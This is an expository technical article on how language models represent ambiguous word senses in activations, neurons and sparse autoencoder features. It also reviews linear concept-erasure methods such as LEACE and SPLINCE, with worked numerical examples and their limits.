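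Distances and probes can also give different results for the same word. Suppose two uses of "bank" meaning a riverside have the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and two uses meaning a lender have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each riverside activation is at right angles to each lender activation, so the distance between them is large. But no straight line separates the two groups, so a linear probe can't classify them correctly. Both groups average to (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero and gives no direction to remove.

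A probe can also separate activations that point in almost the same direction. For example, (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.9998, but a probe that reads the second entry can always tell them apart. Projecting out that entry would remove the distinction and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. The probe's result is therefore more relevant to directional removal than the cosine is, although it doesn't show that the model uses the information.

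The choice of test sentences also affects which layers do best. Vijayakumar and colleagues trained sense probes on BERT using short sentences with the ambiguous word always as the second word, such as "The newspaper fired its editor in chief". The middle and upper layers did best. With longer sentences from news and Wikipedia, all the layers scored about the same, perhaps because some senses were much more common than others in that data. A left-to-right model would have done poorly on the short sentences, because the cue to the word's sense comes after "newspaper".

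The studies by Scott and by Rizwan used different models, sentences and measures, so they don't directly contradict each other. Scott and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether a linear probe could tell the senses apart at each layer. Testing this for one word at a time, with the cue always before the word, would show whether a direction separates the senses at the layer where the distance between them peaks. Projecting out that direction at each layer would then show whether the model's predictions depend on it.

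## Do neurons and features track a word's meaning or its form?

Distances and sense probes use a whole activation, but researchers can also look for a concept in individual units, either the model's neurons or features that a second network learns from its activations. A unit that fires for "bank" in every sentence might represent both lenders and riversides, or it might represent only the word's form. Either way, deleting the unit to remove the concept of lending also removes something the model uses for the river meaning.

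An MLP neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, passes it through a nonlinear function to get a single number, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector" because the context changes how strongly it fires but not the vector it adds. A neuron that fires equally for "muddy bank" and "savings bank" makes the same addition to both, so any difference in meaning has to come from other neurons or from attention.

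### Why one neuron fires for both senses

On the superposition account, a neuron that fires for both senses of "bank" represents two separate concepts. The pairing is arbitrary, and the same neuron could have represented lenders and Korean poetry instead. Later layers can still distinguish the concepts based on which other neurons are firing. If this account is right, the neuron should also fire for "lender" and "shore".

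If the neuron instead detects the word form, it should fire for "bank" in any sentence but not for "lender" or "shore".

A neuron can also mix meanings without superposition or a shared word. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, Anthropic, 2023) gives an example with a single neuron that is either on or off. It receives one of four equally likely inputs, A, B, C or D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts the token after A correctly but has to guess among three tokens for the other inputs, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training would therefore favour the mixed neuron.

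### Same word or same meaning?

Ait Hou and Hwa designed an experiment to separate the effects of word form and meaning. They compared a model's neurons in pairs of sentences of four kinds, which an ambiguous word like "bank" can illustrate:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | two lenders' banks | a lender's bank and a river bank |
| **Different word** | a bank and a lender | a bank and a kick |

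The sentences came from SemCor, a collection of mid-20th-century texts in which people labelled each word's sense. The researchers chose 407 nouns and verbs with two clearly different senses and about ten sentences per sense on average. They recorded how strongly every MLP neuron fired at the word in each sentence, then calculated the cosine between these sets of numbers for each pair of sentences. They did this for nine models, from the 110-million-parameter BERT to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

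In all nine, two senses of one word overlapped more than two words with one sense. The average cosines in the largest model were 0.117 and 0.076. To compare layers, Ait Hou and Hwa define a *lexical contribution ratio*:

R = (same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (same word, same meaning − different word, different meaning)

Suppose that sharing a word adds an amount a to the overlap and sharing a meaning adds b. The ratio R is then (a − b)/(a + b). An R of zero means that form and meaning contribute equally, and the share from form is (1 + R)/2. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the share from form fell from about 87% to about 65%.

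In the larger models, R also started high and ended low, but it did not always fall steadily. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, R dropped from 0.91 to 0.26 by layer 10, rose to 0.48 at layer 20, and then fell again. R averaged 0.45 in the 70-billion-parameter version.

This calculation works only if the two contributions are additive. Ait Hou and Hwa report that any interaction between them was below 0.04 in every model. That is small compared with the gap of 0.119 between the two key conditions in GPT-2, but the same gap was only 0.041 in the largest model.

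In Wikipedia sentences containing 20 nouns, sharing a word again produced more overlap than sharing a meaning, so the result doesn't depend on old texts. GPT-2's ratio was even higher here, falling from 0.98 to 0.57.

However, two features of the design probably exaggerate the role of word form. Seven of the nine models read from left to right, so they can't separate a word's senses at the word itself when the cue comes later. This can't fully explain the result, because BERT and ELECTRA, which use the whole sentence, showed the same pattern. Dictionary synonyms also rarely mean exactly the same thing or appear in the same kinds of sentences, so the comparison may underestimate how much overlap a shared meaning produces.

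Ait Hou and Hwa also argue that the models' neurons do more than inherit the word form from the token embeddings, because R was higher in the first layer of the left-to-right models than in the embeddings alone. In GPT-2 the difference was tiny, at 0.74 against 0.71, and R fell to 0.63 by the second layer. These numbers fit equally well with a signal that enters with the embedding and then fades.

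### Neurons that separate senses

An average over thousands of neurons could hide a few that follow meaning closely. To find them, Ait Hou and Hwa took the difference between a neuron's average firing for the two senses of a word and divided it by the standard deviation within each sense. They called a neuron *sense-selective* if the result was above 2, and *sense-blind* if the result was below 0.5 and the neuron fired more than the median. In the 12-layer models, under 1% of the neurons in each layer were sense-selective for a typical word.

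Some of those neurons may have passed by chance. With five sentences per sense, the minimum in the study, about 1.3% of neurons would score above 2 if their firing were normally distributed noise. With ten sentences per sense, about 0.03% would.

Linear probes trained on the sense-selective neurons identified the sense with 91% accuracy, compared with 69% for randomly chosen neurons and 42% for sense-blind ones. Probes on all three groups identified the word itself about 85% of the time. But the researchers seem to have selected the neurons using the same sentences on which they tested the probes. That would raise the accuracy for the sense-selective neurons and lower it for the sense-blind ones, whose 42% is worse than guessing between two senses.

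The contrast was much weaker for the 20 Wikipedia nouns, where classifiers that used only sense-blind neurons in GPT-2 reached 84% accuracy, compared with 90% for the most selective quarter of neurons and 88% for all neurons. Part of the 84% may reflect some senses being much more common than others. Many neurons may also each carry a trace of the sense that is too weak to stand out alone. A direction in activation space can add up these traces, so a sense can have a usable direction even if hardly any neuron is selective for it.

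### Switching the neurons off

To test whether the model uses these neurons, Ait Hou and Hwa replaced their outputs at the ambiguous word with their averages over the whole dataset. They measured the change in *perplexity*, which is higher when a model predicts text worse. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to guessing among 20 equally likely tokens. *Specificity* is the size of the difference between the perplexity changes for the word's two senses. The main test used GPT-2 and 53 words, with 142 neurons in each group.

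| Neurons replaced | Change for sense A | Change for sense B | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 | 0.32 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 | 0.24 |
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 | 0.66 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 | 2.52 |

Ait Hou and Hwa report that removing sense-selective neurons is 6.6 times as specific as removing sense-blind ones. That figure averages the scores for the two selective groups. Sense B accounts for most of it, and the ratio for sense A is under three.

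The random neurons make the result for sense A look even weaker. Replacing them changed the perplexity for sense A by 0.64, more than the 0.55 change from replacing that sense's own neurons, although in the opposite direction. The random neurons also scored slightly higher on specificity than the sense-blind neurons, but the table gives no reason to think that sense-blind neurons are worse than random ones at targeting one meaning. The effect for sense B is much larger than any effect of replacing random neurons, and is better evidence that selective neurons matter.

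The effect also seems to be smaller in larger models. In models of up to 345 million parameters, removing selective neurons changed the model's output probabilities three to five times as much as removing the same number of blind or random neurons. In models with 12 or 13 billion parameters, the ratio was only 1.2 to 2.1.

Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that sense-blind neurons spread the damage from an edit across a word's meanings. In tests on individual words, such as "match", removing these neurons affected both senses about equally. But in the larger test, removing them hardly affected either sense, so they can't explain much of the collateral damage from removing a concept, at least in GPT-2.

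Sense-blind neurons, which track a word's form, may matter more when an edit writes something new into them. The researchers tested this with ROME, which changes a model's predictions by rewriting weights in one MLP. They tried to change the prediction for one sense of a word without changing it for the other. Standard edits scored 0.519 for selectivity, edits restricted to sense-selective neurons scored 0.540, and edits restricted to sense-blind neurons scored 0.512. The improvement over standard edits is statistically reliable (p = 0.002) but only about 4%. Protecting the sense-blind neurons therefore helped a little, and most of the spillover between senses must have another cause.

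### A subspace for word form

Word form may be easier to find as a set of directions than as a set of neurons. For each of 62 words, Ait Hou and Hwa subtracted the average neuron activity for the word's synonyms from the average for the word. This should cancel the shared meaning and leave mostly the form. They then found the principal components of the 62 differences and projected out the first 20, which is directional removal with 20 directions instead of one.

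Removing 20 directions lowered the lexical ratio from 0.65 to 0.41 in GPT-2 and from 0.59 to 0.29 in a Pythia model with a billion parameters. Those directions make up less than 1% of the dimensions in either model. After 50 directions were removed, sharing a meaning produced more overlap than sharing a word.

The GPT-2 results are inconsistent. The paper reports that the gap between the two conditions narrowed from 0.119 to 0.047, but also that same-word overlap rose by 0.019 and synonym overlap fell by 0.054, which would have widened the gap to 0.192. The signs of these two changes are most likely reversed, since switching them gives almost exactly the reported gap. Removal would then have made uses of the same word less alike and synonyms more alike, as removing word form should.

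It is also unclear how well the subspace generalizes to words that weren't used to compute it. Sixty-two difference vectors span at most 62 dimensions, so removing 50 of those dimensions almost automatically brings each word's average close to that of its synonyms. If the researchers measured the overlap on the same words, the reversal at 50 directions was nearly guaranteed. A vocabulary of tens of thousands of words might need many more than 20 directions.

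A similar subspace built from 393 pairs of words with neighbouring embeddings, without any sense labels, had an overlap of 0.19–0.25 with the original. That is well above the 0.03 or so expected by chance, but the new subspace still misses most of the original.

### From "the" to "the" in mathematics

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to find better units than neurons. It rewrites each activation x as a sum of learned directions:

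x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f measures how strongly that feature is active. Features usually far outnumber dimensions, but training penalises the total of the f values, so only a few features are active for any one token.

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on the 512 neurons of a small one-layer transformer. Among the most common features they found were *token-in-context* features, each of which responds to a particular token in a particular kind of text. A single SAE had over a hundred features that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. The smallest SAE, with only 512 features, had one for "the" in mathematical writing, which made the model more likely to predict words such as "denominator" next.

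The number of features an SAE can learn affects whether each feature represents a token in general or only in a particular context. The smallest SAEs had features that seemed to fire on every instance of one token, such as a capital P at the start of a word. In larger SAEs, these split into many features for the same token in different contexts. Similarly, a small SAE might have one feature for "bank", while a larger one might have separate features for "bank" in financial and geographical texts.

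An SAE can split a word more finely than a dictionary does. In a larger SAE, the feature for "the" in mathematical text split into several, including one for machine learning and another for abstract algebra, though "the" means the same in both. Distinguishing the two fields helps the model predict the next word, because "dataset" is likely in one and "subgroup" in the other. An SAE could therefore divide the lending sense of "bank" among features for mortgages, central banks and robberies, and a researcher who wanted to remove that sense would have to find all of them.

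Features for single tokens can also appear without the model learning anything. Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights of their transformer and trained an SAE on the shuffled model. The SAE still had many single-token features, such as ones for "span" and "file", but most of its other features made no sense. So a feature for the word "bank" may show only that the word was in the input.

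### Testing SAE features on ambiguous words

If SAE features represent meanings, a word's strongest feature should change when its meaning does. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) introduced a test of this, PS-Eval, in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*. It has 1,112 pairs of contexts that share a word. The word has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the rest, such as the "space" where astronauts walk and the "space" between someone's teeth. An SAE passes on a pair if its most active feature at the word differs when the meanings differ and matches when they match.

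The tests mainly used SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small. Larger SAEs did better, but only up to a certain size. Two newer designs, TopK and JumpReLU, aim to reproduce activations more accurately with the same number of active features. Both scored lower on PS-Eval than the older ReLU design, and TopK scored lowest. Similarly, SAEs in deeper layers reproduced activations less accurately but separated different meanings more often.

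An SAE can reconstruct activations accurately without learning separate features for a word's senses, because its training objective rewards only small errors and few active features. Suppose the activation for "bank" has a component of 3 along a direction for the word form and a component of 1, at right angles, for whichever sense is present. A single "bank" feature can then capture nine-tenths of the activation's squared length in either sense. Adding a feature for the sense would reduce the remaining error but increase the penalty for active features. The SAE might reach a lower total loss by using its capacity for other features instead.

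The same example shows a limitation of PS-Eval. If the SAE learned features for the two senses, its strongest feature would still be the one for the word form, so the SAE would fail the test even though its second-strongest feature tells the senses apart.

The ranking of designs also depends on which score is used. Minegishi and colleagues ranked them by F1, which combines the proportion of same-meaning pairs that share a top feature with the proportion of pairs sharing a top feature that have the same meaning. An SAE that used one top feature for everything would get 100% on the first and 50% on the second, for an F1 of 0.67, without separating any senses. Specificity is more relevant here, because it is the proportion of different-meaning pairs that have different top features. Specificity was the score that rose with depth, and it was higher for SAEs trained on the output of attention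 than for those trained on MLPs or the residual stream.

Ait Hou and Hwa counted every SAE feature that was regularly active for an ambiguous word, not just the top one, and checked whether each fired about equally for both senses. In a GPT-2 SAE with about 32,000 features, 18–32% of these active features did, depending on the layer. Quadrupling the number of features in the SAE made no clear difference, which fits Minegishi and colleagues' finding that the benefit of a larger SAE levels off. In a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the range was 19–36%.

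They interpret these as features for a word form rather than a concept, but their own example doesn't fit that description. One feature fired about equally for both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "kick", and was active on 47.5% of all inputs. A feature active that often can't identify a particular word. It may track something more general, such as grammar or position in the sentence, which need not differ between senses. The 18–36% is therefore the share of features that don't separate senses, and some of those may not be word-form detectors.

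### The dispute over clean neurons

SAEs became popular because researchers thought that neurons were too mixed to interpret. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) restate this view: each neuron contributes to several features, which vary with context. Others have begun to defend neurons, including Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), who found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that tracing a model's computation takes no more neurons than SAE features.

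Cammarata estimates that 90% of neurons have one main job and about another 7% have two related jobs. He attributes most of the apparent mixing to *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing and branches out to related things. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He cautions that the percentages depend partly on how much weight one gives to weak firing.

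The "diy" neuron first tracked a word form and later a meaning, so form and meaning may not be rival explanations for every neuron. If neurons generally develop this way, the mouth of an animal and the mouth of a river might share a neuron because one meaning came from the other, while lenders and riversides would probably share one only through the word "bank". Under superposition, lenders and riversides could share a neuron for no reason. Cammarata's account therefore fits the main result of Ait Hou and Hwa's experiment, though neither his account nor superposition predicts how many neurons should separate a word's two senses.

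Shone and Dunlap judge neurons by what they add to the residual stream. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. By this standard, their "John" neuron contributes a single concept, and so would a neuron that promoted "bank" in sentences about both lenders and rivers. A model's neurons could therefore meet this standard without distinguishing the senses of a word.

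The same gap affects tests of neuron descriptions. Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to write a short description of each neuron they studied. Given the description, another model could distinguish text that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. The description "fires on the word *bank*" could pass this test, because random text rarely contains the word. Testing whether the neuron tracks meaning would require comparing text about financial banks with text about river banks.

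Tigges and colleagues also found that they could switch off the weakest 92% of the expert neurons (neurons in the specialised blocks that the model selects for each token) while increasing the model's loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 models. Larger models needed more neurons for each token, but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 38% to 22%. These results concern how many neurons a model uses rather than what each one means, and inneratom-ai has yet to test the 90% estimate. But if a token depends on hundreds of thousands of neurons, deleting the few neurons most selective for one sense of "bank" may not delete that sense.

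Removing a direction could damage other meanings even if features don't overlap in neurons, because they may still overlap in the residual stream. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that models probably compress features into overlapping directions in the residual stream but not in their neurons. One reason is that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. Another is that compression is much more necessary in the residual stream.

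GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, so 36,864 neurons write to a residual stream with 768 dimensions. At most 768 of their output vectors can be at right angles to one another. Turner and colleagues similarly point out that even a perfect set of features would have to pass through the residual stream. If GPT-2 had a separate neuron for each sense of "bank", removing the direction that one of them writes would still remove part of what many other neurons write.

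## What does the mathematics allow when meanings share a direction?

Directions in a crowded residual stream usually overlap, and the damage from removing one depends on how much they overlap. The angle between any two directions gives their exact overlap.

Let u be a unit vector for a meaning to keep, v a unit vector for a meaning to remove, and ρ the cosine between them. Then u has a part along v and a part at right angles to it:

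u = ρv + √(1 − ρ²) s

We can write u as ρv + √(1 − ρ²) s, where s is a unit vector at right angles to v. The coefficient of s follows from Pythagoras, because u has length one. Directional removal deletes ρv and leaves √(1 − ρ²) s, whose squared length is 1 − ρ². If a later layer measures u with a dot product, the result also falls from 1 to 1 − ρ².

| Cosine ρ | Squared length left | Length left |
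|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 87% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 44% |

Small overlaps do little harm one at a time, but they add up. If 20 directions are at right angles to one another and each has a cosine of 0.1 with u, removing them all would reduce u's squared length by 20%.

A different linear edit can spare u completely:

x → x − [(v − ρu)·x / (1 − ρ²)] v

This also subtracts a multiple of v, but the multiple depends on the dot product with v − ρu, which is at right angles to u. That dot product is zero for u, so u doesn't change. For v the bracket equals one, so v is removed completely. Edits like this are called *oblique projections* because they don't move each point to the nearest point that lacks v.

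Ordinary removal leaves s unchanged, since s has no component along v. But a linear edit that deletes v and keeps u must turn s into u/√(1 − ρ²), because s equals (u − ρv)/√(1 − ρ²). At ρ = 0.9, the result is about 2.3 times as long as s, and any noise along s grows by the same factor. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) proves that every linear edit of this kind must amplify some input by at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). At ρ = 0.9, an edit that deletes v without amplifying any input can at best keep u's direction and 44% of its length.

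At ρ = 1 or −1, u and v lie on the same line, and any linear edit that deletes one also deletes the other.

### Two features on one line

Samanta and colleagues tested this extreme case in a small autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. The input had 16 features, each present 10% of the time, and the narrow layer had four numbers. They gave two features, A and B, exactly opposite directions, then tried to make 30 such models stop reconstructing B while still reconstructing A.

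Detection of B was measured by AUROC, the chance that a random input with B scores higher than a random input without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Removing B's direction lowered the AUROC from 0.853 to 0.499, but it also raised the average squared error for A from 0.020 to 0.046. Always reporting A as absent would give an error of about 0.041, so the edit left no useful information about A.

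The researchers then left the narrow layer alone and trained B's output to stay near zero. B's AUROC fell to 0.504, and the error for A didn't change. But B was still in the narrow layer. Restoring the output's bias, a single number, to its earlier value brought the AUROC back to 0.820.

When the narrow layer could also change, B's vector shrank to about a hundredth of its length. A linear probe could then barely detect B, but a more flexible classifier still scored 0.722.

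Networks can also learn opposite directions on their own. When features A and B occurred independently, 13 of 240 trained autoencoders gave them a cosine below −0.9. When the two never occurred together, 116 of 240 did, although this change also made each feature slightly rarer. The senses of a word similarly tend to exclude each other, since a particular "bank" is rarely both a lender and a riverside. It is therefore plausible that word senses share lines, but there is much more need for sharing in a layer with between two and 16 numbers than in one with thousands.

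### Overlap from a shared word

Two senses can overlap even if their meanings have nothing in common, because they share a word form. Suppose the activation for each sense of "bank" has a word-form part of size a and a sense part of size b, all at right angles:

lender's bank = aW + bF
river bank = aW + bR

The dot product of the two is a², and each has a squared length of a² + b², so

ρ = a²/(a² + b²)

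If the parts are the same size, ρ is 0.5. If the word-form part is three times as large, ρ is 0.9, and removing the direction for the river sense of "bank" leaves the vector for the lender sense with only 19% of its squared length.

Some of the lost length represents the word form rather than its meaning. With a = 3 and b = 1, the vector for the lender's "bank" changes from 3W + F to 0.3W + F − 0.9R. The finance component is unchanged, most of the word form is removed, and a negative river component is added. The damage depends on whether later layers need the word's identity, for example to repeat "bank".

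Removing R alone would leave the lender sense of "bank" unchanged. To find R, a researcher would need examples about riversides that use many different words, so that the word forms average out.

Scott and colleagues measured the cosine between activations for different uses of ambiguous words. It was typically 0.78 in the middle layers of GPT-2 Small and 0.37 in those of Qwen2.5-32B. Projecting the whole activation of one use out of the other would leave 39% of the squared length in GPT-2 and 86% in Qwen. These cosines include everything the two activations share, not just the word form.

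### A direction averaged over two senses

So far v has been known exactly. In practice researchers estimate it from examples, and the examples may mix senses.

Suppose two senses of a word have the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and texts without the concept average (0, 0). If 80% of the examples have the first sense and the rest have the second, the difference of means is (0.8, 0.2), the same mixture as in the earlier fixed vector for "bank". Removing this direction leaves the first sense with about 24% of its original length and the second with about 97%.

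If the first sense makes up a share p of the examples, it loses this fraction of its squared length:

p²/(p² + (1 − p)²)

The two senses' losses in squared length always add up to 100%, so removing one direction can delete all of one sense or part of both. If the loss is split evenly, each sense keeps 71% of its length, which is a poor result whether the aim was to remove one sense or both. With four equally common senses at right angles, each would lose only a quarter of its squared length.

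A researcher can look for this problem by measuring the cosine between each example and the average direction. With a single sense and no noise, every cosine would be 1. In the 80/20 case the cosines are 0.97 and 0.24, and in the 50/50 case they are all 0.71. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering works better when the individual differences agree more closely with their average, but this is a correlation and concerns steering rather than removal. Noise can also lower agreement, so a researcher would still need to check whether the examples form separate groups.

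### Erasure with a guarantee

We can start from a goal, such as making the concept unreadable to linear probes, and look for the smallest edit that achieves it, rather than starting from a direction. *LEACE* (2023) introduced the standard method of this kind, least-squares concept erasure. Its goal is *linear guardedness*, which means that no linear predictor can use the edited activations to get a lower average loss than a constant guess. This must hold for any convex loss function, such as the one used in logistic regression.

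The paper proves that a concept is linearly guarded exactly when the average activation is the same with and without it. A linear predictor's average score for a group equals its score at the group's average activation, so if the two averages are equal, the predictor gives both groups the same average score. With a convex loss, spread around that score cannot reduce the average loss, so a constant guess does at least as well. If the averages differ, a predictor can beat the constant guess by putting a small weight on the difference.

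For a yes/no concept, then, an edit only needs to delete the difference of means, δ. This is why such a concept costs at most one direction. Ordinary directional removal along δ already gives linear guardedness, but LEACE does it with the smallest average squared change to the activations. If μ is the average activation and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together, the formula for a yes/no concept is

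x → x − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ

The part in brackets measures how much of the concept is present, allowing for other sources of variation, and the edit subtracts that amount of δ. (If Σ has no inverse, LEACE uses a substitute called the pseudoinverse.)

The earlier example of an activation (c + n, n), where c is 1 or 0 depending on the concept and n is noise, shows the advantage of LEACE. Removing the difference of means left (0, n), which deletes the n in the first entry along with c. If the concept is present half the time and the noise averages zero, LEACE computes (c + n) − n − ½, or c − ½, and subtracts this from the first entry. The result, (n + ½, n), no longer contains the concept but keeps both copies of n.

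Erasing a label with k classes requires removing at most k − 1 directions. For example, erasing 18 part-of-speech labels from a layer of BERT took 17. An older method, iterative nullspace projection, repeatedly trains a probe and projects out its directions. After 20 rounds it had removed 360 directions, and the labels were still partly readable.

The researchers also erased part of speech at every layer of several language models. In the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA, LEACE raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. A right-angle projection called spectral attribute removal (SAL) raised it to 3.24, and removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Both LEACE and SAL meet the guarantee, so the extra loss from SAL most likely comes from changes that weren't needed to meet it.

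LEACE can work very well when the concept has little to do with the content. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) used it to erase a text's source or language from embeddings, vectors that each represent a whole document. In one multilingual search task, the share of documents whose nearest match was correct rose from 18% to 83%. Scores on unrelated benchmarks didn't fall. Fan and colleagues caution that erasure can still alter content correlated with the erased label. A topic such as finance would be correlated with far more content than a text's language is.

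LEACE minimises the total change, regardless of which other meanings matter. In Samanta and colleagues' autoencoder, it made B undetectable but raised the error for A to 0.044, almost as much as plain directional removal did. They note that this is consistent with LEACE's guarantee, which covers linear readability and the size of the edit but not every other feature.

### Keeping a second concept

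If we know which other concept to protect, we can also require the method to preserve it. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLINCE, which meets the same guarantee as LEACE while leaving the activations' covariance with a chosen label unchanged. For two yes/no labels, it is an oblique projection like the one that spares u. A solution exists unless the unwanted and wanted concepts have the same covariance direction, which corresponds to ρ = ±1.

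They tested it at the last layer of Llama models, using prompts such as "the plumber wanted that". Each profession had one score for gender stereotypes and one for factual gender, as in "waitress". The table shows how much a one-unit rise in each score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she". A value of 1 means no influence.

| Edit | Stereotype, Llama 2 7B | Fact, Llama 2 7B | Stereotype, Llama 3 8B | Fact, Llama 3 8B |
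|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

All three edits removed most of the stereotype's influence, and SPLINCE kept the most factual influence. But the factual influence grew by half in one model and shrank by almost a third in the other, so preserving the covariance doesn't keep the model's behaviour the same.

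Holsteg and colleagues also prove that SAL, LEACE and SPLINCE lose the same linear information. If we train a new linear classifier on the edited activations, without penalising large weights, its predictions are the same whichever edit we used, because the classifier can rescale what is left. For example, directional removal at ρ = 0.9 leaves u with 44% of its length, and a new classifier could multiply it by 2.3, amplifying the noise just as the oblique projection does.

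A language model's later layers usually aren't retrained after an edit, so it matters whether a meaning still reaches them in the form they were trained on. SPLINCE can help with this, but it sometimes fails in middle layers, and the researchers note that preserving the covariance can distort the activations.

### When the average is zero

LEACE works on averages over all the examples. Suppose a concept adds v to the activation in half the contexts where it is present, −v in the other half, and nothing when it is absent. Its average contribution is zero, so the activations have the same average with and without the concept. The covariance between the activations and the concept label is therefore zero, linear guardedness already holds, and LEACE changes nothing.

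Within either context, a linear probe can detect the concept perfectly, because v·x is 0 when the concept is absent and, when it is present, 1 in one context and −1 in the other. The guarantee still holds, since it applies to one linear predictor used across both contexts. A logistic regression trained on all the examples would give every input the same score.

Directional removal along v would delete the concept in both contexts, because it works for either sign. But v is hard to find when the difference of means is zero. In a real sample, the two averages would differ slightly by chance, and LEACE would remove the direction of that chance difference. If the contexts split 60/40 instead, the average contribution would be 0.2v. The difference of means would then point along v, and if nothing else varied with v·x, LEACE would remove the concept completely. So if directions do flip between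 contexts, which the next section examines, a small change in the mix of examples can decide whether the edit works.

A nonlinear reader may not need information about the context. In this example, the absolute value of v·x is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. Two neurons are enough to compute it, one passing on positive values of v·x and the other passing on negative values with the sign reversed. After that layer, a linear probe can read the concept in every context.

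*MANCE* (2026) explains that LEACE equalises the two groups' averages but can leave differences in how the groups spread around them. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* describes applying LEACE to background information at layer 9 of an image model while the model could still train. At that layer, the AUROC of a newly fitted linear probe fell to 0.59, but that of a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. Linear probes recovered within the next two layers.

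An erased concept can become readable again while damage to other concepts remains. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026), researchers used LEACE to erase a measure of how extended an object looks. One attention step later, a linear probe could read it almost as well as without the edit. Redshift, which they hadn't targeted, recovered only partly. Its probe score was 0.105 lower after the first block and still 0.054 lower at the end of the encoder, compared with 0.011 for a control that erased a direction fitted to shuffled labels.

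Nonlinear erasers, such as the one in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), are designed to remove this leftover information, but they also make the representations somewhat less useful.

### One guarantee for all contexts, or one for each

A concept can also leak within contexts when its average isn't zero. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, call this *conditional leakage*, meaning what an edited activation reveals about a concept beyond what the context already reveals. Their proof starts from a standard identity:

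overall covariance = average covariance within contexts + covariance due to differences between contexts

LEACE makes the overall covariance between the activations and the concept zero. If the concept is more common in one context than another, and the contexts still have different average activations, then the covariance between those averages and the concept's frequency in each context isn't zero. The covariance within contexts must cancel it, so a linear probe can still detect the concept in at least one context.

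Suppose half the uses of "bank" are in news and half are in travel writing. The word means a lender in 80% of the news uses and 20% of the travel uses, and a riverside in the rest. The activation has two entries. The first is 1 for news and 0 for travel, and the second is 1 for lenders and 0 for riversides. The average activation is then (0.8, 1) for lenders and (0.2, 0) for riversides.

Applying the LEACE formula sets the second entry to 0.5 everywhere. It also lowers the first entry by 0.3 for lenders and raises it by 0.3 for riversides, so that the first entry averages 0.5 for each sense. In news, the first entry is then 0.7 for a lender and 1.3 for a riverside, so anyone who knows the genre can now work out the sense from an entry that originally recorded only the genre. The edit also makes the genre harder to determine, because the first entries for a lender in news and a riverside in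 travel now differ by only 0.4 instead of 1.

SPLINCE has the same problem. It could preserve the activations' covariance with genre, but that would keep the difference between the contexts, so the sense would still have to be readable within at least one context.

He and colleagues measured conditional leakage in embeddings of 19,237 chest X-rays. They wanted to keep information about pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and hide whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for it. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without.

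After LEACE, a linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the edit, as LEACE guarantees. On new images, an attacker who knew the diagnosis could still detect the tube with an AUROC of 0.771, compared with 0.870 before the edit. Most of this remaining detectability came from nonlinear classifiers; logistic regression reached only 0.606. Part of that 0.606 was sampling error, because the guarantee holds only on the fitting data. When the researchers fitted LEACE on the released images themselves, logistic regression still scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups.

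LEACE also reduced a linear probe's AUROC for the diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731. A nonlinear classifier's AUROC fell by only 0.021, so most of the information about the diagnosis remained in a form that a linear probe couldn't use.

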